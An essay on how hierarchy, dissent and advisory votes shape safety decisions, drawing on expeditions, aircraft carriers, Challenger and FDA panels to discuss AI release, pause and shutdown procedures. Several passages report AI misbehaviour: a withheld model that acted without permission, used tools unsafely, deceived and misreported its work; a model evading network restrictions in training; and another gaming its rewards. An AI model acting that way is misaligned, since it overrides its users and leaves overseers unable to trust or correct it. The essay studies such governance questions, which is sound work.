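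The study measured countries' values, not who gave orders on each climb, so a team from a hierarchical country could have had an easygoing leader. Countries also differ in wealth, equipment and experience. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, including attitudes to risk, but could hardly have captured them all over a century. Their best evidence that teamwork matters is that the pattern did not appear among solo climbers, though it should have if people from hierarchical countries were simply bolder.

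If the result is right, an organisation could easily misjudge the effects of its own hierarchy. An expedition knows the same day whether it reached the summit, but the extra deaths only become apparent across many expeditions. Similarly, a company that launches products on time would notice the benefit of firm leadership well before the harm.

Studies of teams in general are less favourable to hierarchy. *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, by Greer, de Jong and colleagues, combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less able to keep working together (−0.11). A correlation of −0.08 means hierarchy accounts for less than 1% of the differences in performance between teams.

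Greer and her co-authors traced the harm mainly to conflict. It was greater where membership was unstable, where members had different skills, and where people could move up or down the ranking. A fast-growing AI developer probably meets the first two conditions and may well meet the third. (The researchers later corrected the coding of one study, which changed some of the figures for these conditions.)

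*A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* examined the reverse of hierarchy, where several members lead a team together. Across 3,198 teams, shared leadership was associated with better performance. This doesn't prove that sharing leadership helps, because teams that already perform well may find it easier to share.

Greer made a stronger claim in an article by Walsh (2017), saying that a clear hierarchy makes people inside a firm turn on each other when they face an outside threat. That is hard to square with the Himalayan summits. Perhaps the difference is that a storm threatens everyone on the rope equally, whereas a rival company threatens some people's jobs and rank more than others'. In any case, averages over thousands of teams of many kinds are weak evidence about the few teams whose mistakes can kill people.

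### The flight deck of an aircraft carrier

A US Navy aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and much of its crew is about 20 years old. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described how the Navy does this with so few accidents. The researchers followed two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under a total of four captains.

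They had expected a steep military hierarchy with constant formal orders and salutes. They often found one, but not in flight operations, which the crew usually ran as if rank hardly mattered. Officers from different units planned the next day's flying by arguing and bargaining, in person and by phone, and a superior settled the matter by direct order only when they deadlocked, which was rare.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a stop right: under the proper circumstances, he had the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking anyone. Superiors might review or criticise his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. This is the one-objection rule with a very large panel, so it must produce false stops. The Navy accepts them because a short delay does far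 less harm than a crash.

The crew also checked each other constantly. When a jet lands, a hook on its tail catches a cable stretched across the deck. Four engines below deck control the cables and absorb the force, and separate teams in separate compartments set each engine for the weight of the incoming aircraft. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the hook, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people listened as the teams called out the settings, and two other stations repeated them.

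By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced Navy personnel estimated that the whole fleet had six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Part of the reason is that the Navy had arranged the work so that the four teams were unlikely to make the same error at once. They could all be wrong together only if the control tower gave them the wrong figure, and the tower had its own checks.

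Rank still mattered on the carriers, and Rochlin and his colleagues called it the lubricant that made the informal arrangements work. Since everyone's place was settled and promotion followed known rules, officers had less reason to hoard information or undermine each other. This may be why the carriers' crews avoided the conflict that Greer's team found in other hierarchies, where people could compete for position.

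### Central and local control at the same time

The carrier study was partly a reply to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people manage them. His argument rests on two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. When a system is tightly coupled, trouble spreads fast and there is little slack to stop it.

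Complexity calls for local control, because the people nearest the equipment have to investigate surprises and improvise. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time to debate and everyone must follow the same prepared steps at once. Perrow's conclusion depends on the combination:

| System | Example | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, loosely coupled | Post office | Either kind works |
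| Simple, tightly coupled | Dam | Central |
| Complex, loosely coupled | University | Local |
| Complex, tightly coupled | Nuclear power station | Both at once |

Nuclear operators should follow procedure without hesitation but also be free to depart from it when it does not fit the situation. Perrow thought no organisation could reliably achieve both. His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a small fault and the operators' misunderstanding of it led to severe reactor damage within hours.

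Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, argued that an organisation can combine central control with decisions made on the spot if it changes its structure to suit the situation. A senior officer told Rochlin's team that the Navy's different ways of organising lay over each other like transparent sheets. Many officers changed roles several times in one day of flying. Central control came largely through training and shared routines, so people who had to decide on the spot tended to make compatible decisions.

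A good safety record can't settle the dispute. Perrow expected accidents to be inevitable but rare, so years without one are consistent with his view. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book, points out that the original research covered only parts of larger organisations. Flight operations, for example, are one of an aircraft carrier's many tasks, and the rest of the ship may run differently. The book also describes a gun drill with a step nobody could explain until a First World War veteran recognised it as left over from when a soldier held the horses. High-reliability organisations probably preserve some useless habits too, and an admiring visitor could mistake them for the cause of success.

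The carriers' method also depended on practice. A deployment of six to eight months involved 8,000 to 10,000 landings. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by only two weeks, the researchers saw greater risks to people and equipment.

The email assistant's failure at two in the morning resembles Perrow's difficult case, because the company may never have seen a fault like it and private messages are going out every second. A developer can train engineers for such failures and rehearse with them. It has far fewer chances to practise launch decisions, because it may release only a handful of major models a year and each one is new.

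### The decision to launch Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the decision to launch almost hour by hour.

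NASA had four levels of approval. Contractors certified their own hardware, and then project managers, the shuttle programme manager and the head of space flight each reviewed the result. This is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, which should make mistaken approvals rare because people at every level can refuse. But reviewers who never see the evidence add no protection, however strict they are.

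Since 1982 NASA had classed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after damage on an earlier flight, it placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s. The two top levels did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy's project did not classify seal erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no anomaly reports to higher levels. According to a later chapter of the commission's report, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk.

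NASA did poll people about this launch. At about 1 p.m. on 27 January, after crosswinds forced a postponement, managers asked all the appropriate personnel whether the shuttle could fly the next day. Nobody raised a problem with the boosters. But Thiokol's engineers in Utah did not meet to discuss the forecast cold until about an hour and a half later, so the poll accurately recorded what people thought before they had looked at the relevant evidence.

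By evening the forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). In a telephone conference with NASA, Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, argued that the cold would make the seals stiff and slow to close. NASA's managers asked him to quantify the danger, but he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, nevertheless recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

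Mulloy disputed the reasoning, and another Marshall official, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at that moment Thiokol in effect had the right to stop the launch.

Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. It involved four managers and roughly ten engineers. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that it was having no effect. Jerry Mason, the most senior person in the room, then said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

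| Person at Thiokol | Role | Earlier that evening | Part in Mason's poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Mason | Senior vice president, Utah operations | Took part in the conference | Conducted it |
| Robert Lund | Vice president, engineering | Recommended against launch | Asked |
| Joe Kilminster | Vice president, booster programmes | Would not recommend launch | Asked |
| Calvin Wiggins | Vice president, space division | Took part in the conference | Asked |
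| Roger Boisjoly | Seal specialist | Argued against launch | Not asked |
| Arnold Thompson | Supervisor, rocket motor cases | Argued against launch | Not asked |
| Robert Ebeling and the other engineers | Various | Ebeling had raised the alarm that afternoon | Not asked |

All four managers supported the launch. In his testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), Mason said he polled only managers because "we had already established that we were not going to be unanimous". He believed that everyone had already given an opinion and that some of the engineers had changed their minds. When the chairman asked whether any of them had said so, Mason answered "Not per se, no." Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking in favour of launching.

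Some engineers may have made Mason's interpretation easier by saying little. Ebeling did not confront the managers that night, and ten years later he said on television that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center. After Kilminster read out the new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one answered. An engineer who objected would have contradicted his own vice president in front of the company's customer.

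Lund gave a different explanation for his change of mind. Normally Thiokol had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. This reversal of the burden of proof mattered at least as much as the poll. Wrongly going ahead is so much worse than wrongly stopping that nobody should have to prove failure is certain to justify a stop.

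Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about bad weather for the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought the question belonged at his own level and had been resolved. At five in the morning he told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had ended in favour of launch. Lucas did not pass this on either, because he was outside the reporting line. Aldrich, the head of space flight, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

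The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Lucas testified that he would have objected had he known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. People say such things more easily after a disaster, and *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes how much the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Still, the testimony about who knew what is hard to dismiss. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported at the time that commissioners also questioned why the final countdown forum had apparently not polled each main contractor.

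### Making junior people speak in the cockpit

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet crashed near Portland, Oregon, because it ran out of fuel while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear fault. Other crew members knew the fuel was low and mentioned it, but not forcefully enough to make him land.

The industry's response became known as crew resource management, a form of training that began around 1980 and is now used by airlines worldwide. The captain keeps the final authority, but a first officer who sees a problem has to state it, say how serious it is and propose an action, then repeat the warning if the captain does not respond. "We have fifteen minutes of fuel and should turn for the airport now" is much harder to overlook than a remark about the fuel gauge. Captains learn to ask for the crew's views before announcing their own. Some hospitals have borrowed the idea for surgery,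 with a nurse reading out a checklist that the surgeon must answer.

Instructors can see in a simulator whether crews speak up more after training. It is harder to tell how many crashes the training has prevented, because fatal airline accidents are rare and aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Crews in a simulator also know that an instructor is watching, which may make them more willing to speak up than they would be beside a bad-tempered captain on a real flight.

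A duty to speak can also fail in practice. In 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship and sank it, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of a foundation for safer anaesthesia, the submarine's sonar operator and flight control technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. APSF (2003) describes the crew as having had a culture of high reliability and lost it within hours. A developer that merely writes a duty to speak into its safety framework should therefore not expect much from it.

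### Who contributes and who gives the order

The captain of an airliner, the officers of a carrier and the managers at Thiokol all had the final say, but the people below them differed in how much they could act on what they knew. Anicich drew a similar distinction when he told DW that mountaineering would always need strong leadership because coordination is so crucial. A single leader can still hear from an expedition's most junior climber before it sets off.

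Boisjoly himself accepted this division. He told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. He complained that nobody had asked or polled him about the decision. Thiokol could have met that complaint with an advisory vote, which takes a few minutes. Mason could have asked all fourteen people in the room for their recommendation and sent the count to NASA with the company's answer. If Boisjoly's memory of the discussion is right, Aldrich might have learned that four managers favoured the launch and most or all of the engineers opposed it.

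The person who can stop an operation need not be the person who can start it. A sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck can suspend flying but cannot launch a jet, so his authority does not create a rival plan. It also suits what he knows, because he can see that someone is standing in the wrong place even if he knows nothing about the mission.

Better information would not have removed the pressure on Thiokol's managers, however. They had listened to their engineers for hours and understood the objection, but they changed their recommendation anyway while a major customer waited on the telephone. When the person who gives the final order has a strong reason to prefer one answer, hearing from more people may not be enough. Someone without that reason also has to see the vote count and have the power to act on it.

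## Release decisions

Thiokol's managers had to answer one question in one evening, whereas a developer preparing a release has to answer several over days or weeks, usually with different people answering each. The engineers who choose the tests shape the result before a chief executive approves the release. A staff or public vote could improve some of these answers and make others worse.

### The steps of a release

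A release has roughly five steps. For the email assistant they might look like this (the times are rough estimates):

| Step | Question | Fact or values | Who has the evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capabilities | What can the assistant do, and how often does it go wrong? | Fact | Test teams, outside evaluators | Days to weeks |
| Judging thresholds | Is it capable enough to need stricter safeguards? | Fact, if the threshold is clear | Test teams, specialists in the danger | Days |
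| Judging safeguards | How often can an attacker get past them, and is that rare enough? | Fact, except for "enough" | Security staff who attack the assistant | Days to weeks |
| Accepting residual risk | Are the benefits worth the harm that may still happen? | Mostly values | Executives have the reports; the people affected know what the harm would cost them | Days, or months if the company sets limits early |
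| Choosing date and audience | Who gets it first, and when? | Values and business | Executives, product and sales staff | Often until a rival launches |

Voting on a measurement makes no sense. If the assistant leaked messages in 3 of 40 tests, that is the result even if a thousand employees believe otherwise. But people outside the test team can suggest what to test. A customer who writes half her emails in Portuguese might have asked for the one test that mattered, and the company could have invited such suggestions without revealing secrets.

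According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, in February 2025 members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though the launch was close, competitors were rushing out their own models, and he was finishing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

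A staff vote on the day of the warning would mostly have measured how worried people were, and a week later there was little left to decide. When a disagreement is about facts and the company has time, more testing is better than a vote. If the chief executive had been less willing to wait, though, a vote on whether to take the week for more testing might have been useful.

Testing does not settle every question about a threshold. Under Anthropic's rules at the time, as Infobae described them, stricter safeguards applied if a model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make or use such weapons. Specialists can read the same results and disagree about what counts as significant help, so the decision-maker should see a count of their opinions, as with any panel.

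Evidence on safeguards is dangerous to share and easy to misread. An attacker with a simple program can make 500 attempts very quickly, so an attack that works once in 500 attempts is a greater risk than it sounds. The company would do better to ask a few people who have tried to break the assistant than to poll all its staff. Some of these people should not report to whoever is responsible for the launch.

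Specialists have no such advantage in deciding whether to accept the residual risk. Suppose the tests suggest that the assistant will send a private message to the wrong person about once in two million emails. A security engineer can defend that estimate, but she knows no better than anyone else whether saving an hour a day justifies the risk. Some of the people whose messages would leak are not customers, because customers also exchange emails with people who aren't. A wider vote would add most on this question, and the voters would not need the dangerous details. The vote would do harm if the company presented the estimate as firmer than it was, because the voters would then have accepted a risk that nobody had described to them.

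The last step can make the others easier. If the company first releases the assistant to 500 customers, it can easily withdraw it, and after a month it will have records of real failures. People voting on the wider release would then have better evidence than anyone had before the first one. Choosing who goes first also raises questions of fairness, on which staff and customers may have useful opinions. The exact date is a poor subject for a wide vote because competitors and investors would like to know it.

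### Asking staff what a model can do

Anthropic has surveyed its employees to help judge whether a model could replace its researchers. This is the nearest thing so far to a staff vote on a release. The judgment matters because a model that can do AI research could help build its successors faster than people can check them.

A staff survey is a good way to find out whether a model can do a junior researcher's job. An automated test can measure whether the model fixes a bug, but a junior researcher also has to notice when an experiment isn't worth finishing. Colleagues who give the model work every day see how often it fails to do that. In the survey they only report what they have seen, and they don't have to decide whether the company should release the model.

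The wording of the question can change the result a good deal. Two people with identical experience could answer differently because "could replace a researcher" might mean today or after three months of building tools around the model, and might mean doing most of the job or all of it. Their interests can also affect their answers, since a yes might delay a launch and would imply that the company could do without some of their colleagues.

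A company will want to follow up on surprising answers, but this can also distort the result. Suppose 20 researchers answer, each of whom is right 80% of the time, and the model can do the job. About 16 of them will say yes. Managers go back to those 16 to check that they understood the question, and half of them change their answer. That leaves 8 yes votes out of 20, so a company that follows the majority wrongly concludes that the model can't do the job, even though nobody lied. Following up makes sense when a question is vague, but the company should question the people who said no just as closely, and publish both the first count and the revised one.

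Outside measurements can help check a survey. In November 2026 METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This doesn't contradict a survey in which most researchers say that no model could replace them, because a tool can speed up a job without taking it over. But it suggests that asking only about replacement could miss most of what matters.

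### Advisory votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, has used advisory votes for decades. For a difficult application, it can convene a committee of outside experts, usually with one member who represents consumers. The members read briefing documents, question the agency and the manufacturer in public, and hear from patients and other scheduled speakers. They then vote on questions the agency has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

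All the members vote at the same time, so nobody can wait to see how a respected colleague votes. The agency then reads out each member's vote, and the members explain their reasons. This keeps the votes fairly independent while still holding each expert accountable for their opinion. The agency can overrule the result.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went against its advisory committee when it approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. One large trial had suggested a benefit and another had not. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency approved the drug in June 2021 because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee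 members resigned, and two House of Representatives committees investigated.

The agency approved the drug despite the vote, but the vote made the disagreement public and forced the agency to defend itself. The agency also approved the drug for a reason it had not put to the committee. An AI developer could similarly ask its reviewers whether the safeguards passed the tests, then release the model because a competitor's is worse.

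The comparison is limited because the FDA does not sell drugs, whereas a chief executive who receives an advisory vote on a model usually gains from releasing it. A closer equivalent would be a committee that advised a regulator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and auditing. According to the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. None of the five principles gives employees or the public a vote, but an authority with that power would have no product of its own to launch and could set up advisory committees.

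### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

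Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* described findings that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It did worse than the earlier model in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* noted that the Journal's report had not identified which evaluations these were.

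The model had improved in one respect, because it was less likely to give up on a task when it hit an obstacle, a fault that OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between laziness and acting without asking. An email assistant that can't find an invoice might stop and say so, or it might log in to the customer's accounting software without asking to get it. The second assistant would delight some customers and appall others. OpenAI could learn a lot by asking them, because this part of the decision concerns what people want from the product.

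Customers have less to contribute on the false reports. A model that misdescribes its own actions makes every other step harder, because testers and users have to check for themselves what it did. Informed voters would be very unlikely to accept that in exchange for a more persistent assistant.

Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. The Associated Press (2026) described the concerns as "voiced by its researchers", which shows where the objection came from but not whether the researchers could have insisted on it. If OpenAI followed Appendix B of its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and the chief executive or a delegate decided. However, the framework concerns severe harm, and a model that exceeds its instructions or gives a false account of its work does not necessarily cause any, so OpenAI may have used another procedure. It is also unclear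 whether any reviewers wanted to release the model.

The timing makes the decision harder to interpret. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting on AI. Three days earlier, the company had disclosed that another model, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, had got around its network restrictions during training. Outsiders can't tell whether the same test results would have stopped a launch at another time. If OpenAI had published a count of the recommendations its reviewers made before the executives decided, people could at least have seen how strong the safety case against release was.

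### Dangerous evidence and leaks

A company that wants more people to vote on a release has to decide what to show them. The full evidence on the email assistant includes the tricks that still fool it. A redacted summary could give the number of tricks, how much skill they take and what an attacker would gain, without explaining how any of them works. That is enough for most voters to judge the remaining risk.

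Whoever writes a summary chooses what to leave out. Amodei conceded in September that this is true even of Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked who would decide whether a risk report was good enough, and doubted that anyone could specify one that a determined company would find difficult to game. Voters who see only a summary face the same risk. An independent person who has read the full evidence should therefore confirm that the summary is fair, and should be free to attach a dissenting note.

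A sworn panel avoids some of these problems. The company could choose 15 or 20 employees at random from those with suitable expertise, have them sign a confidentiality agreement, and show them everything in a secure room. It could add outsiders on the same terms. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic already gives outsiders this kind of standing access. Amodei's essay proposes giving evaluators access like an employee's, which follows the example of bank supervisors, as Parekh (2026) pointed out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. But thezvi wrote that evaluators get less than the companies promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. Companies would probably resist a sworn panel for the same reason, particularly its outside members.

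Evidence is much harder to keep secret when more people vote on it. If each voter had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with 20 voters and about 86% with 2,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and people may be more careful with a list of attacks than with gossip, but at any plausible rate the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of voters.

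Staff opinions about releases already leak without a vote. In November, more than two dozen sources described fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI that unreleased models were too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (Daily Sabah) reports that some of them thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back releases even when this is costly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

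Two dozen people is a lot of sources for a news story but a small fraction of the staff of two large companies, so readers could not tell whether most of their colleagues agreed with them or hardly any did. An advisory vote would show how many agreed, and if the company published the result, employees would have less reason to take their opinions to a journalist. A published result might also embarrass the company more than the leak did, which is presumably one reason no company has tried this.

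A secret ballot lets employees vote without fearing a manager's reaction, but it doesn't keep the evidence or the result secret. It also works poorly in small groups, because if all five members of a panel vote against a launch, everyone knows how each of them voted. Secrecy is probably worth having for a large staff vote, but the FDA's method seems better for a panel of specialists, because a decision-maker needs to know whether the person who objected tested the safeguards. The company would then have to protect those specialists from retaliation in some other way.

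### When the developer's shares are on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. This complicates a vote on releasing a major model, because the release can move the share price. US law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public does not have, or to pass it to others who will. Information is important in this sense if a reasonable investor would probably consider it so when deciding whether to buy or sell. Regulation FD also restricts what a listed company may tell selected investors and market professionals before it tells the public, unless they have agreed to keep the information confidential.

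Insider trading rules do not forbid a staff vote, but an employee who receives a ballot about an unannounced model, or learns that 60% of the safety researchers voted against it, becomes an insider on that subject. The company would have to stop all the voters from trading until it had announced the decision. Listed companies often do this around their quarterly results, but a company that held a vote every few weeks would leave its employees few days to sell shares. With a sworn panel of 20, only those 20 people would have to stop trading. Members of a citizens' assembly could accept the same terms. A vote of the whole public would have to rely on public information.

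The company could also publish the result as soon as the vote closes, outside trading hours. The FDA's committees, whose votes can be worth billions of dollars to a manufacturer, again offer a precedent. Nasdaq halted trading in Biogen's shares on the day the committee discussed its drug aducanumab. The company would also need to word confidentiality agreements carefully, because US rules forbid using them to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator.

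A statement about safety can affect share prices in ways its author may not intend. Amodei's essay mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own where possible, partly for security, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News. If the evidence for a vote contained a similar remark, voters could use it to trade shares in companies other than Anthropic, so the trading ban would have to cover those companies too.

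Securities law can also give people outside the company some reason to trust its statements. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October listed a delay in training its next model among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, accepted that Anthropic really had delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A company that told investors it held advisory votes and published the results would run a similar risk if it quietly withheld a result.

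### What competitors do in the meantime

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, and Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race Amodei had hoped not to start began anyway. He told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that "it's not totally clear-cut."

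A panel can read a report, discuss it and vote within a few days, a small part of the months spent waiting. The harder problem is that competitors can change the circumstances after people have voted. Staff might vote in March to hold a model back until its safeguards improve, and in April a rival might release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Some voters would then prefer to release, because their own model would add less danger than before, while others would see the rival's release as a reason to keep waiting. The company could ask at the start how people would vote if a rival released first, or it could hold a second vote, but it should not assume that it knows what the first group would have said.

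Competition for staff might help spread advisory votes on releases. Amodei wrote that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and that once a few have, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If skilled researchers wanted a say in releases, a developer that offered an advisory vote might recruit some of them, and its rivals might copy it. This is speculative, and the evidence for the general effect is an executive's account of his own company's influence. But it suggests that the first company to try such a vote would see benefits as well as drawbacks.

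### Fourteen days

Waiting periods could give voters the time they need. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would try one. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. During that time it can use the model for security and safety work if it has found that doing so is safe. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones.

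The wait therefore applies to one internal use and does not determine when customers get the model. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of all leading developers, a period an agency could extend. The Straits Times reported that he called Anthropic's version an experiment and that the company may lengthen it.

Critics thought the wait far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumed that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI, and calculated that the waits would add 84 days in all. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,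 by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both calculations depend on guesses about technology that does not exist yet, but the point about the previous model is hard to dispute.

The length of the wait also limits who can take part in the decision. The extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took almost a week. If testing took seven days and a fair summary took three more, four days of a 14-day wait would remain. In that time, a panel of employees who already knew the subject could read the summary, question the testers and vote. A vote of all staff would be possible but hurried, and most people would rely on their team leader's opinion. A citizens' assembly would not fit, because it usually meets over several weekends. It might fit into 60 or 90 days if the organisers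 had chosen and trained the members beforehand.

Voters could also decide where safety research ends and capabilities research begins, which Anthropic now decides alone. The boundary is often unclear, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Tech Trenches objected that the company draws this line itself and that outsiders could not check when a delay began or ended. A panel that included outside evaluators could rule on borderline projects during the two-week delay and report afterwards whether the company had kept to it.

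According to Parekh, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks harmful requests. The pause depends on a condition instead of a fixed date, so a panel would have time to examine the evidence properly. This also leaves more to the company's discretion, because somebody has to judge when the classifiers are good enough. A recorded vote on that question by people who had seen the results of attacks on the classifiers would be a modest addition to the procedure.

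The 14-day wait has the opposite weakness, because nobody has to make a judgment when it ends. If the tests have raised a serious doubt by day 13, whoever has the doubt must persuade the company to extend the wait, or research with the new model can start on day 15. Anthropic could instead require a panel to record a recommendation before the research begins. The panel could be wrong, and the chief executive could still overrule it, but the company could no longer go ahead simply because two weeks had passed.

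## Stopping and restarting a model

When a model misbehaves, the developer has to decide whether to stop it and, later, whether to restart it. Stopping is urgent and usually easy to reverse, while restarting can nearly always wait and may let the model do something that nobody can undo. A company can therefore give the two decisions to different people, though arguments about who should control the "off switch" often treat them as one decision.

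### Why a stop can't wait and a restart can

Suppose the email assistant is forwarding ten private messages a minute to an unknown address. If the engineer on duty halts it immediately, the leak ends. If she spends half an hour checking first, another 300 messages go out. If she waits a day for a staff vote, 14,400 go out.

She doesn't need to be sure that the leak is real. Leaving the assistant on for another hour risks an hour of leaking, while switching it off means losing an hour of service whether or not the alarm is false. If an hour of leaking is 100 times as bad as an hour without the assistant, she should stop it whenever the chance of a real leak is above 1%. Many people could make that judgement, so the company can give many of them the right to stop the assistant. A vote would be too slow, and it would fail if only one person had seen the worrying log.

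By the next morning the assistant is off and no more messages are leaking. Customers lose some service each day it stays off, but the engineers have time to find the fault and other people have time to examine the repair. If the company restarts the assistant too early, more private messages may leak, and the company can't get them back.

The difference is smaller when a mistake stays inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved copy in February 2026. At OpenAI, a research program can keep running after the company cuts off its model output, CIOL pointed out, so engineers may still have to shut down the program itself.

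### OpenAI's time limits

OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Raj reported in November that an order to stop a research job takes effect within 35 seconds.

The 30-minute rule covers the most serious alerts, which go to the safety, security and research teams. It rightly requires OpenAI's staff to show that an alarm is false if they want the work to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that the shuttle's seals would fail.

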